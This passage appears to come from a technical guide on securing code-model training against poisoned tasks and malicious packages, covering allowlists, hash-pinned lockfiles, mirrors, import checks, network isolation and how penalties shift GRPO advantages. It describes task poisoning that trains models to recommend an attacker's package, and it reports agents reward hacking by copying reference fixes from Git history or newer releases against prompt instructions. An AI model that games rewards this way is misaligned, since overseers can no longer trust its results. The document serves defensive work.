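Approving every package that exists in the registry would let in packages that attackers have registered under invented names. The check would save a developer nearly all this work, since it takes only one query per name, but it would stop only the invented names that nobody has registered.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in its own method, adaptive unlearning, which trains models to stop inventing packages. The method looks up each package name in a copy of PyPI's index, reinforces the names it finds and suppresses the rest. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method reinforces it, and nothing in the training process would reveal the mistake. The paper calls this "oracle poisoning", where the oracle is the source used to decide which names are valid.

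Their remedy is to use a copy of the index audited for such registrations. It's the right idea, but PyPI has about 857,000 names, and auditing them all is far more work than reviewing the packages the tasks need. An unaudited copy would still help a little, because it excludes names registered after the developer made it.

Churilov calls the precondition for oracle poisoning rare because only about 1% of the invented package names he tracked had been registered after six months. That is fair for names the model invents by chance, but the 1% figure doesn't apply when an attacker plants tasks, because the attacker chooses the name and can register it beforehand.

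*Names Can Hurt*, published in August 2026, provides strong evidence against existence checks. It tested 300 prompts on a small Llama model that can run on a user's own machine, with a larger Llama as backup. Its detector flagged suspect packages 179 times, and 90 of those flags were for names already on PyPI. With repeats removed, the 90 flags cover 36 different names, all of which an existence check would have approved. The paper describes them as squats (names taken to exploit a mix-up) or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

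That description probably goes too far, since they did not inspect every package. At least 54 of the 90 flags were for the import names of well-known libraries, including 36 for `pil` and 10 for `faiss`. The models may well have written correct import lines in many of those cases. The mapping table could not clear them, because the detector checks it only when PyPI has no package with that name. About a third of the prompts were also adversarial, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary work. But any system that installs a package under the name in the import line is still at risk, because it would fetch the lookalike.

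Tests of a detector can hide this weakness. In the Bayesian study, a detector that only checked the registry got a perfect score, because the correct answers also came from the registry. The study rightly treats that score as meaningless. An existence-based allowlist tested this way would get the same misleadingly perfect score.

Checking a package's status as well as its existence would help a little. Thirteen of the npm names that Churilov's models suggested were placeholders that npm had put up after removing malware. A check that only confirms that a name exists would approve them. PyPI now marks archived and quarantined projects, and a checker can read those markers. These status checks would still miss a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

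### One list or a list per task

The developer can apply the twelve-package list to every task or give each task its own list. A separate list for the headings task would need only Beautiful Soup and its two dependencies. *No More Import Errors* notes that a valid import isn't necessarily appropriate. A single list would allow all twelve packages for the headings task, including an image library that no scraper needs.

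Who writes the separate lists matters more than their length. If the dataset supplies a list with each task, an attacker who writes a task also writes its list and can approve `bs5` for the one task where it does harm. Reviewers would need 200 hours to write 12,000 lists at a minute each. The practical approach is to review one main list and have a script select packages from it for each task.

| | One list for every task | Lists that arrive with the tasks | Selections from one reviewed list |
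|---|---|---|---|
| Packages to review in the example | 12 | 12, plus whatever the public dataset lists | 12 |
| Packages open to the headings task | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| What a planted task can use | Any of the 12 | Anything the attacker lists | Only its selection from the 12 |
| Room for a different correct solution | Most | Little | Little |

An allowlist can also be too narrow. The reference solution for the headings task downloads the page with `urllib.request`, so a list based on it would leave out `requests`. But the models that Twist and colleagues tested always used Requests for scrapers, so every attempt would fail and the model would learn nothing from the task. It is more sensible to choose packages for each kind of work. All web tasks could share Beautiful Soup, Requests and their dependencies, eight packages in total.

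Giving each type of task its own selection from the main list also limits the damage if somebody compromises an approved package, provided that each container holds only the packages selected for its tasks. A malicious release of `pillow` would then affect image tasks but not scraping tasks. Selections help less against a poisoned task, because the main list already excludes the attacker's package. A single list is probably good enough for a run of simple, similar tasks.

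Tasks set in existing repositories also need a list of each repository's own modules, because their code imports local files such as `settings`. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026), a study of generated code for industrial controllers, first checked all imports against a single list, and its checker mistook local modules for invented packages. After the study added a separate set of local module names for each repository, the share of human-written samples flagged for an invented import fell from 15.5% to 4.2%, and the checker still caught a made-up package name.

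A planted repository could abuse this exception by including a folder called `bs4` that contains hostile code. Python uses the first module it finds with the right name, and it normally searches the program's own folder before the installed packages. The script that collects local names should therefore reject any that match an approved import name or a standard-library module. This will sometimes reject a legitimate copy of a library, which a reviewer can then compare with the original.

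## Pinning versions and keeping the list up to date

The twelve-package list specifies package names but not releases, so a malicious update from a stolen PyPI account would still be allowed. The developer can prevent this by pinning each package to exact files. Those files become outdated, so someone also has to decide when to replace them.

### From names to files

In Python, the developer pins a version with `==` and adds the hash of each approved file, since the package's owner may upload more files to the same release later. pip's *Secure installs*, part of the installer's documentation, gives this example:

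```
FooProject == 1.2 \
  --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 \
  --hash=sha256:486ea46224d1bb4fb680f34f7c9ad96a8f24ec88be73ea8e5a6c65260e9cb8a7
```

| Part of the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `FooProject` | The package name |
| `== 1.2` | The only release that pip may install |
| `sha256` | The method for calculating the hash (pip refuses weaker ones here, such as MD5 and SHA-1) |
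| `2cf24d...` | The hash of one approved file, for example the source archive |
| `486ea4...` | The hash of another approved file, for example a prebuilt one |

pip installs a file only if it matches one of the two hashes. Once any entry has a hash, pip demands an exact version and a hash for everything it installs, including transitive dependencies, because an attacker could otherwise get in through an entry without one. The allowlist therefore needs twelve entries, and installation stops with an error if somebody forgets `soupsieve`.

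The developer can make this stricter with `--require-hashes`, which also rejects a list that has no hashes at all, and `--only-binary :all:`, which blocks source archives because installing them can run their author's code. pip 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes`, which weakens the check, and a training system has no good reason to use it.

A lockfile is a complete record of the chosen package versions and their hashes. The common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce one because it records versions without hashes, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out. uv, Astral's Python package manager, writes lockfiles that work across operating systems and Python versions, so a lockfile may list several versions of the same package. In an example from Astral's *Resolution*, NumPy appears as 1.24.4 for Python 3.8, 2.0.2 for Python 3.9 and 2.2.0 for anything later. A reviewer would have to approve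 all three, so it's simpler to have uv choose versions only for the operating system and Python version in the training container.

In JavaScript, npm's lockfile, *package-lock.json*, records each package's version, the address it came from and a hash, which may still be SHA-1. npm updates this file when it changes the installed packages. If an agent can edit the lockfile in its container, the file will record the packages the agent adds but won't block them. The approved copy therefore has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write.

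A date cut-off is a looser control because the installer ignores everything uploaded after the date but still accepts every older package on the registry, so it can't replace the allowlist. It helps with choosing versions for the lockfile and hiding newer releases that contain a task's solution. pip added this option as `--uploaded-prior-to` in January 2026, according to *What's new in pip 26.0* by pip team member ichard26 (2026).

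uv's equivalent, `exclude-newer`, checks the upload time of each file, so it also excludes a file that somebody adds later to an old release. It doesn't cover packages that come from Git. Its error messages also treat newer files as if they didn't exist, so in a training log, a request for a package first published last week would look like a request for an invented one.

A private mirror is the developer's own copy of part of a registry. If it holds only approved files and the containers can't reach any other source, an attempt to install an unapproved package such as `bs5` fails. Date cut-offs work through a mirror only if the mirror passes on the original upload times. JFrog's *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* explains how to check this in its mirror software. AWS, which hosts mirrors through its CodeArtifact service, notes that older records may lack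 an upload time and advises customers to treat those versions as unverifiable.

A prebuilt image already contains the packages, so the container doesn't need to download anything when a rollout starts. The training system should refer to each image by its hash, because someone can later give the same name to a different image.

These controls work well in sequence. The developer uses a date cut-off to choose versions, records their hashes in a lockfile, copies the approved files to a mirror and builds the images from that mirror.

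### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash confirms only that the file is the approved one. If the reviewer missed malicious code in that file, the file will still pass the hash check and reach every container.

The hash also has to come from the developer's own records. PyPI supplies one with each download link, and pip uses it to detect damaged downloads, but an attacker who can replace the file on the server can probably replace that hash too. A similar problem arises if the developer runs pip with `--require-hashes` and copies the hashes it reports into the lockfile. pip's documentation recommends this as a convenient way to start a list, but it is safe only if somebody reviews the downloaded files before using them, because the copied hashes will match whatever the server sent.

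Hashes don't cover code that a package downloads later, either. A small, unchanging file can fetch a different program each time somebody installs it.

### How long malicious releases stayed available

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen upload token to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular Python library for calling language models. PyPI quarantined the project 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. The attackers did the same to `telnyx`, whose malicious release was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI estimated from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40–50% of installations had no pin and took the latest version.

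The malware collected credentials and files and sent them to the attackers. Willison (2026) reports in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that one of the two LiteLLM releases took effect as soon as somebody installed it, while the other took effect only when a program imported it. A check on import lines would have missed the release that took effect on installation, because its malware could run in a container where no program imported LiteLLM.

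A week later, an attacker hijacked axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. According to the lead maintainer, the attacker gained access to the maintainer's computer through elaborate social engineering that involved a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces parts of the maintainer's account.

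The malicious axios releases added a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`, which downloaded and ran a remote-access program during installation. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) dates the attack to between 00:21 and 03:25 UTC on 31 March, while Endor Labs lists the first release's exposure as about three and a half hours.

| Attack | Time from release to removal | Pin with hash from before the attack | One-day waiting period | List of package names only |
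|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 h 32 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Lets it through |
| `telnyx` | 3 h 42 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Lets it through |
| axios 1.14.1 | 3 to 3.5 h | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it if the list covers transitive dependencies |

A list of names would have helped against the axios attack because nobody would have approved `plain-crypto-js`. In the other two cases, the malicious code was inside the approved package.

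A pin protects containers only between updates. A developer who refreshed the LiteLLM lockfile during those two and a half hours could have pinned the malware along with its correct hash. A waiting period, or cooldown, covers this gap by ignoring releases until they reach a certain age. PyPI's example uses a three-day wait. The JavaScript installer pnpm waits one day by default from version 11, while npm's wait is off unless the user sets it, according to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*.

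Attackers can only partly prepare for waiting periods. The first version of `plain-crypto-js` appeared about 18 hours before the malicious axios release, according to Endor Labs. An attacker could publish such a dependency months ahead, but the malicious axios release itself would still have to be public for the whole waiting period, and people could inspect it during that time.

Waiting before installing a new release helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and fewer would do so if everyone waited. Security researchers who scan new uploads would still find some attacks. But LiteLLM is a popular package, and malware in an obscure dependency may take longer to find. A training run rarely needs this week's releases, so it can usually wait a week or more.

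Registries are also trying to make such releases harder to publish. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a process in which a release becomes installable only after a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This should stop an attacker who has only a stolen upload token, but it might not stop one who controls the maintainer's computer, as in the axios attack.

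### What an old list costs

Pinning a package to a fixed version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. In training, an unfixed flaw matters most when the package processes data from an untrusted task. For example, an old version of Pillow with such a flaw could open a malicious image from a public dataset.

A waiting period before new package versions can be installed also delays security fixes. When npm's wait blocks a fix, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error, according to npm's *Config*. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default. Skipping it is sensible for a public website under attack, but a training system in isolated containers can usually hold the fix until somebody has read it.

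Models trained with old library versions also learn outdated usage. Pillow 10, released in 2023, removed the constant `Image.ANTIALIAS`, which many programs used when shrinking images. A model trained with Pillow 9 gets full reward for thumbnail code that uses the constant, but that code fails with newer versions. Libraries published since the last review are missing from the allowlist, so the model can't practise using them.

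If the owner of a pinned release marks it as withdrawn, installers skip it unless the pin is exact. If the registry deletes the file, or quarantines the whole project as PyPI did with LiteLLM, a container that downloads its packages can't install even a clean older version, so correct programs fail. A mirror or prebuilt image prevents these failures, but it also keeps supplying releases that the registry removed for being malicious, so whoever runs the mirror has to follow security advisories.

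### Updating the list

Good reasons to update a training run's packages are a security advisory, a withdrawn release, a task that needs a newer interface, or a scheduled review, perhaps every three months. Most new releases are not reason enough on their own. An advisory may also affect an indirect dependency such as `urllib3`, which is on the list because `requests` depends on it.

1. The developer chooses a cut-off, say seven days ago, and generates a new lockfile using only releases from before then. The cut-off should also apply to transitive dependencies. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* describes how the tool does this for npm by passing the date along when it generates the lockfile. If the fix for `urllib3` is newer than that, the developer can exempt that one package and review it with extra care.
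2. A reviewer compares the old and new lockfiles. uv keeps versions that are already in the lockfile unless something forces a change, so an update to one package shouldn't produce many differences. Any package name that wasn't there before gets a full review, which is where `plain-crypto-js` would have stood out. For an updated package, the reviewer reads what changed between the old and new files.
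3. The developer copies the approved files to the mirror and rebuilds the images that contain `urllib3`, with hash checking on. If each kind of task has its own selection from the main list, the image tasks need no rebuild. With something like SWE-Master's 13,000 container images, this saves a lot of work.
4. A script reruns the trusted reference solutions in the new images, along with a sample of programs that earlier models wrote and that passed. The model-written programs matter because the reference solution for the headings task uses `urllib.request`, so it can't reveal that scrapers using `requests` have stopped working.
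5. The developer gives the new list a version number, records which programs changed their result, and keeps the old lockfile and images for comparison.

Updating twelve packages takes perhaps a day, most of it spent reading. With several hundred, the developer would probably need to update a few at a time.

### Why changing the list changes the reward

The packages in the container help determine whether a program passes. Suppose six of the model's eight attempts at the thumbnail task use `Image.ANTIALIAS` and two use `Image.LANCZOS`, which works in both old and new versions of Pillow. With Pillow 9.5, all eight pass and the model learns nothing from the task. With Pillow 10, only the two that use `Image.LANCZOS` pass. Those two get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get about −0.58.

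These are the same numbers as in the poisoned task where two of eight attempts used the attacker's package. GRPO penalizes a failed program the same way whether the cause was an attack, a list change or a genuine mistake. Here the developer might welcome the result, since the model learns the interface that still works. But the developer should choose it deliberately, because a careless update could just as easily teach the model to avoid a good library that somebody forgot to install.

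If an update makes every attempt at a task fail, the model learns nothing from that task, but the pass rate drops and the developer may think the model has got worse. If the list changes while a group of attempts is still running, two identical programs can get different rewards, so training reinforces one and discourages the other.

A rolling waiting period can change which package versions are available even if nobody edits the list. If pip in the containers ignores releases less than three days old, new releases become available each day, and the same program can pass on Tuesday and fail on Wednesday. With a lockfile, uv saves the calculated cut-off and changes it only when it chooses versions again. *Protect Against Supply-Chain Attacks with Release-Age Cooldown*, from the documentation for the Python package builder Fromager, describes a cut-off that stays fixed from the start of each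 run. A training run should also use a fixed date.

Code checkers raise the same issue. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained code models with several kinds of reward. One was based on Pylint, a program that looks for errors and poor style in Python code without running it. The reward was Pylint's score out of 10, divided by 10. They fixed Pylint's version and rules to keep the reward consistent throughout training.

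If Pylint's version isn't pinned, a new release with an extra rule could cut a program's reward from 0.8 to 0.7. If every attempt in a group lost the same amount, the advantages would stay the same. But if the rule penalised only some attempts, the model would learn to avoid whatever those attempts had in common. Pylint also reports imports that it can't find, so a change to the installed packages could affect the score even if Pylint's version stayed the same.

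The Pylint reward affected what the models learned. One model trained on it alone scored 67.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 53.9% when trained on test results. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report what happens when the checker changes during training, so their work supports keeping the checker fixed but doesn't measure how much damage that prevents.

### Freezing the list or updating it during a run

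The simplest policy is to freeze the lockfile, images and any checkers until the run ends. The same program then gets the same reward throughout, apart from tests that are unreliable for other reasons. Anyone who keeps the images can also reproduce a disputed score later. The list will become slightly outdated, which hardly matters over a few weeks but matters more if training continues for months.

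A long run may need planned updates instead. The developer lets all current attempts finish, switches to the new list and records its version with every reward from then on. If the pass rate changes after the switch, the developer can run a set of saved programs under both lists to estimate how much of the change came from the packages. It's even better to run this comparison before the switch. If no results change, the update is unlikely to disturb training, but if many do, it's probably worth leaving the update for the next run.

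| | Frozen for the run | Versioned updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the same program | Stays the same | May change at each switch |
| Security fixes and new interfaces | Wait for the next run | Arrive at planned points |
| Extra work during the run | Little, barring emergencies | Review, new images and comparison runs |
| Most suitable for | Runs of days or weeks | Training that continues for months |

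Freezing versions during a run seems the better default, because an old library usually does less harm than an unexplained change in the reward. The developer should make an exception if an approved release turns out to be malicious, stopping the containers that hold it and replacing any credentials it could have reached. The affected tasks should stay out of training until clean images are ready, much as SWE-Master leaves out attempts whose container fails to start. Giving attempts at these tasks a reward of 0 would teach the model to avoid a library that may soon be available again.

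The malicious code may also have interfered with the tests, so rewards from the affected containers are suspect even if they look normal. If the developer can't rule out interference, the safest course is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the release entered the images.

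## Enforcing the list while generated code runs

The lockfile and images determine what the training containers hold at the start, but the model can still write any package name. A developer can refuse unapproved packages when building the image, before the program runs, whenever the program imports a module, and when the container tries to reach the internet.

Suppose an agent finishes the headings task with this program.

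```python
from urllib.request import urlopen
from bs4 import BeautifulSoup

def headings(url, fast=False):
    page = urlopen(url).read()
    if fast:
        import bs5
        return bs5.headings(page)
    soup = BeautifulSoup(page, "html.parser")
    return [h.get_text() for h in soup.find_all("h2")]
```

The agent also writes a `requirements.txt` file that lists `beautifulsoup4` and `bs5`, and a README with the instruction `pip install bs5`. The tests never set `fast=True`, so they all pass.

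### Reading the code before it runs

A parser turns source code into a tree of statements, called an abstract syntax tree (AST), without running it. Python's standard library includes a parser, so a basic import check takes little code.

```python
import ast

APPROVED = {"urllib", "bs4"}

def unapproved(source):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
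            found |= {a.name.split(".")[0] for a in node.names}
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            found.add(node.module.split(".")[0])
    return found - APPROVED
```

For the program above, this function returns `{"bs5"}`, although no test reaches that line. The condition `node.level == 0` skips relative imports such as `from . import settings`, which load the program's own files.

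A parser can't find every import, because some programs work out a module's name only while they run. A plugin system, for example, may load whatever modules a settings file lists. The check also doesn't cover what `bs4` itself imports or confirm that the `bs4` in the container is the real Beautiful Soup.

### Checking each import as it happens

Python lets a developer install an import hook, a function that runs when a program tries to load a module and can block the import. The hook covers module names that the program computes at run time and imports made by other packages.

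In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had nine language models from OpenAI and Anthropic write small neural networks or ordinary Python programs to play unpublished games. The allowlist had 24 modules: NumPy and 23 from the standard library, such as `math`, `re` and `random`. The system rejected all other imports, both when it checked the AST and at run time. It also rejected relative imports and some built-in functions, including `open`, `exec` and `eval`.

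The accepted code ran in a separate process with an empty working folder and a time limit. The process used Python's isolated mode, in which Python doesn't search the program's own folder for modules, so a planted folder called `bs4` would have no effect. But tasks set in a repository usually need to import local files, so they can't always use this mode.

The system flagged some suspicious patterns without rejecting them. Of 3,719 networks, 210 were flagged, and 193 of those contained a `while` loop. Leaving out the flagged networks changed no success rate by more than 0.023. A training team could introduce an import check the same way, at first only recording violations, to find out how much good code the check would block.

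The instructions didn't fully match what was enforced. The prompt for writing networks permitted NumPy, `math` and standard modules written purely in Python. The standard module `textwrap` fits that description but isn't among the 24, so a model that imported it would have followed the instructions and still failed the check.

This allowlist is too narrow for most coding tasks. It would reject both scrapers from the headings task, and ordinary programs often use `open`. The hook also needs to allow the modules that approved packages import. Beautiful Soup imports `soupsieve`, and NumPy imports standard modules such as `os` that aren't on Lehmann's list. The developer can add these names, let approved packages import what they need, or load those packages before the generated code starts.

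Lehmann assumed a "non-adversarial writer", meaning a model that might break the rules by accident but wouldn't try to get around them. That seems reasonable for a hosted model answering a few requests. The assumption is less safe in reinforcement learning, because if one attempt happens to get past the check and pass the tests, GRPO makes whatever it did more likely. A poisoned task could also include code that deliberately targets the hook, and that code may be able to interfere with the hook because both run in the same process. The parser and the hook are still useful for finding which names a program uses, but the developer should rely on the image and the network for containment.

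### Leaving unapproved packages out of the image

If the image holds only the twelve approved packages, any import of `bs5` that runs will fail with an ordinary error. This is more reliable than a hook, which the generated code could disable. Restricting the image also covers transitive dependencies, since a package that needs something unapproved won't load.

The image usually contains more than the task's own packages, however. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, often has its own Python environment. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for building security-related coding tasks, reports that agents recovered solutions from installed packages, including some in the harness's environment. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, mounts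 the harness and grading tools as read-only folders. This protects the tools from changes, but a generated program may still be able to import from those folders. It's safer to run the program in an environment that contains only approved packages.

Building images in advance also saves time. In tests by Du and colleagues, container setup took a median of about 1 second with a prebuilt image and 36 seconds when the system had to build the image first.

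Many datasets supply an image with each task, and an attacker who writes the task may also control its image. If `bs5` is already installed in the image, the code can import it even without network access. The developer should therefore build the images from the reviewed mirror, or at least compare the packages in every supplied image with the allowlist.

### Closing the network

An image stays limited to approved packages only if agents can't download others. A firewall can block connections by destination, but it usually can't tell which package a connection is for. If PyPI is an approved destination, agents can download every package on it. The only registry the containers can reach should be the developer's private mirror.

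Some connections may have to stay open. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft training framework in which agents run on separate machines and call the model through a gateway. The network policy allows outbound connections only to listed services, which presumably have to include that gateway.

The agent must not be able to change these rules. Du and colleagues put their firewall in a sidecar, a separate container that runs beside the agent's and has privileges the agent lacks. The firewall can apply one set of rules while the agent works and another while the tests run.

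Wang and colleagues instead block internet and package-manager access by filtering commands. A command filter can log the package name in `pip install bs5`, which makes its log more informative than a firewall's. But it covers only the commands it recognises, and in a study by He and colleagues, agents downloaded source code with several kinds of tool, including the package installer. A command filter therefore works best as an addition to a firewall.

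A closed network also limits the damage if an approved package turns out to be malicious. The LiteLLM malware, for example, needed a connection to send stolen credentials to the attackers.

Installing packages requires a source to download from, but most tests don't, so a system can allow downloads during installation and block them during tests. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that writes and runs its own experiments. The system opens the network while it installs dependencies and obtains data, then closes it while the experiment runs. This keeps experiment code from sending results out or downloading results that somebody else has computed. The code also has to report its measurements through a read-only program, so it can't change how the system measures success.

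AutoResearchClaw isn't a reinforcement learning run, but the same separation would work in one. It restricts when packages can be installed but not which ones. A request for `bs5` during the installation phase could succeed, and the package's installation code would run with network access. A training team can avoid this by installing everything from the mirror when it builds the image, so that every rollout starts offline. The headings task would still work, because its tests serve a saved page from a local address.

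The table shows what each control would do about `bs5`, depending on where the name appears.

| Where `bs5` appears | Import parser | Import hook | Image without `bs5` | Closed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An import that the tests run | Refuses it | Refuses it | Import fails | No effect |
| An import that the tests never run | Refuses it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A module name worked out at run time | No effect | Refuses it | Import fails | No effect |
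| An install command that the agent runs | No effect | No effect | No effect | Installation fails |
| A requirements file or README that nobody uses during training | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Package names in text that never runs

None of the four controls checks the agent's `requirements.txt` or README. The tests don't install anything from them, so an attempt that lists `bs5` there passes as easily as one that doesn't. The reward for passing then also reinforces the line that lists `bs5`.

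The tests ignore this choice, so updates for and against it should roughly cancel over many attempts. Training would leave the habit in place if an attacker has already planted it.

Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a model to import `bs5`. Failed imports in an offline image may teach it to use `bs4` again, but they don't discourage it from listing `bs5` in requirements files. The model could end up importing the right package in its code while telling users to install the wrong one. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it follows from how the reward works. The attack could still succeed, because installing a package can run its author's code.

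The developer therefore needs a separate check on package names in everything the agent writes:

- **Imports in all code files**, including files that no test loads. The checker compares these with the approved import names.
- **Entries in requirements files**, such as `requirements.txt` and `pyproject.toml` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. The checker compares these with the approved package names. It should also refuse entries that point to a Git repository or another registry, unless somebody has reviewed them.
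- **Install commands** in scripts, documentation, comments and the agent's own session. These also need the list of package names.

The checker has to distinguish import names from package names, since `bs4` is correct in an import line but refers to Richardson's dummy package in a requirements file.

The developer can use pip itself to check a Python requirements file. With the option `--dry-run`, pip works out what it would install without installing it. If pip can reach only the mirror, the command fails when the file lists a package the mirror doesn't have. The developer should block source archives here too, because pip may have to run code from them to find their dependencies.

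Package names in ordinary sentences are harder to judge, because mentioning a package isn't always recommending it. An agent may write that `bs5` doesn't exist, or that an older version of the program used it. It seems better to automate the check for imports, requirements files and install commands, and have a person read a sample of the other mentions. The checker should also record where each name appeared, since the developer may want to score an import differently from a line in a README.

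### What training systems restricted in 2026

Several developers described network and package restrictions in 2026. The five systems in the table used them mainly to keep agents from copying existing fixes, not to stop poisoned tasks or hostile packages. Many coding tasks ask an agent to fix a bug that a project's developers fixed long ago, so the solution is available online. An agent that copies it can pass the tests without solving the problem, and training then reinforces searching for existing fixes. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended work.

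Two of the five are reports on new models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an openly released model from IQuest Research for command-line work.

| Source | What it blocked | What it left available | How often agents took shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Outside network access, later Git commits, and leftover files that could reveal the solution | Third-party dependencies for offline rebuilding, and earlier Git history | Confirmed cases stayed below 2% during training, with the defences on |
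| Du and colleagues | Outside connections, through a firewall with rules for each phase, and Git history while the agent worked | Test dependencies in the image, and read-only tools | Before the defences, 1.9% downloaded the reference fix and 4.6–20.5% read the Git history |
| He and colleagues | General outbound traffic and Git | Listed services and the task's local files | No figure |
| Wang and colleagues | Internet and package-manager commands, Git history, and local copies of the solution | The repository as a single commit, in a working environment | Without the restrictions, 16% of runs retrieved the solution, and up to 40% for one model |
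| *IQuest-Q1* | Outside resources, through network limits or by intercepting tool calls | Legitimate dependencies and task resources | No figure |

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, testing 26 combinations of agent and model in 5,174 runs with the Git history present and the network open. They instructed the agents in the prompt not to retrieve the reference solution. They used a set of rules to flag possible retrieval, then a language model to classify whether each flagged agent had found and used the solution. Agents still retrieved it, mostly through the Git history, so an instruction in the prompt evidently cannot replace enforcement.

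These runs tested finished models, and the training that followed was supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on their tasks for future work. The figures from Du and colleagues come from developing a reinforcement learning system, but the 1.9% doesn't separate package downloads from other ways of fetching the fix.

The low figure in *MiMo-V2.6* isn't directly comparable because it comes from a run with the defences in place and includes only confirmed cases. Before training, the developers had an agent search the prepared environments for weaknesses, fixed what it found, and repeated this until it found no more. Even so, each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate close to 2% could mean several hundred cases per step. All these systems used several defences together, so it is hard to say how much the network restrictions achieved.

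The models still improved with the network closed. Under these restrictions, He and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 tasks and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. Du and colleagues report gains of 5.8 to 9.4 points on the same benchmark with three harnesses. Neither group compared its runs with otherwise identical ones on an open network, so the effect of the restrictions on these gains remains unknown. The tasks came with prepared environments, which makes working offline much easier.

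An allowlist can reuse much of this machinery. One useful idea from *IQuest-Q1* is to return an explicit message when the system blocks an operation, so the agent can continue without that operation. An agent that sees only a failed connection may waste many turns trying to repair the network.

But these systems wouldn't necessarily stop a poisoned package. Keeping a task's third-party dependencies makes sense when the danger is a leaked solution, but if an attacker wrote the task, `bs5` could be one of those dependencies, and it would work offline. Audits that look for copied fixes and altered tests probably wouldn't flag it either. The developer still has to compare each image's contents with a reviewed list.

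### Newer releases that contain the solution

If a task is to fix a known bug in an old version of a library, the next release may contain the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that agents took solutions from newer releases of the project they were supposed to fix. Its network isolation therefore blocks access to other versions of packages as well as the project's online repository.

An exact pin keeps later releases out, but an approved package can still leak a solution. The main allowlist includes a recent version of `requests`. If a task asks the agent to fix a bug in an old version of `requests`, the approved copy in the image may contain the fix. Neither the import check, the hash nor the closed network would block that copy.

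The script that selects packages for each task should therefore leave out the project the agent has to repair. Wang and colleagues remove installed copies of that project, along with build files and cached downloads. If another package in the image depends on `requests`, the developer can install the task's own old version instead of the approved one. If agents may install packages from the mirror, the mirror should offer only releases from before the task's starting date. The same precautions apply to the harness, because a coding agent's own software may well use `requests` too.

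## Scoring solutions that use an unapproved package

If the image doesn't contain an unapproved package such as `bs5`, a program that imports it fails its tests and gets a reward of 0 without any extra rule. An attempt can still pass if the image came with `bs5` installed, or if the checker found the name in a requirements file that no test uses. The training system can then set the reward to 0, set it below 0, drop the attempt from its group, or return an error and let the agent try again.

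GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group, so these responses also change what the model learns from the other attempts. The two groups below are made-up examples with eight attempts each.

### When only the attacker's package passes

The first group comes from the poisoned task described earlier. Two attempts pass with the attacker's package and get an advantage of +1.73, while six fail with approved packages and get −0.58.

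Giving zero reward to solutions that use an unapproved package removes the attacker's gain. All eight attempts now score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This won't undo an existing habit of using unapproved packages, because that requires a group in which some attempts pass with approved ones.

With a reward of −1 for using the package, the two attempts that used it get an advantage of −1.73, and the six failed programs get +0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write those six programs again, although none of them works. Their bugs probably differ, so some of the effect will cancel out, but the model could learn whatever they have in common, such as giving up early.

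A milder penalty doesn't fix this. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group with only two different rewards, a penalty of −0.1 produces the same advantages as −1. SWE-Master's version skips the division, so the size matters. There, a penalty of −1 gives advantages of −0.86 and +0.29, and a penalty of −0.1 gives advantages a tenth as large. A developer who wants a penalty could also leave failed programs out of the update whenever their advantage is positive, though nobody seems to have tested this for packages.

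If the system drops the two attempts before it calculates the average, the six remaining failures have equal rewards, so again there is no update. If it drops them afterwards, the six failed programs keep their advantage of −0.58, and the model learns to avoid ordinary code because that code scored lower than the attacker's package.

Returning an error also leads to no update here, because the two agents try again with approved packages and fail like the rest, so every attempt scores 0.

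### When an honest solution uses the wrong library

The second group attempts the headings task. Its image contains `lxml`, a reliable library that isn't among the twelve approved packages. Three attempts use `lxml` and pass, one passes with only the standard library, and four fail. For the last row of the table, suppose the agent rewrites the three `lxml` programs, after which two pass and one fails.

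| Response | Poisoned group: 2 with the attacker's package | Poisoned group: 6 failures | Honest group: 3 with `lxml` | Honest group: 1 with the standard library | Honest group: 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Reward of −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.13 | +1.89 | +0.38 |
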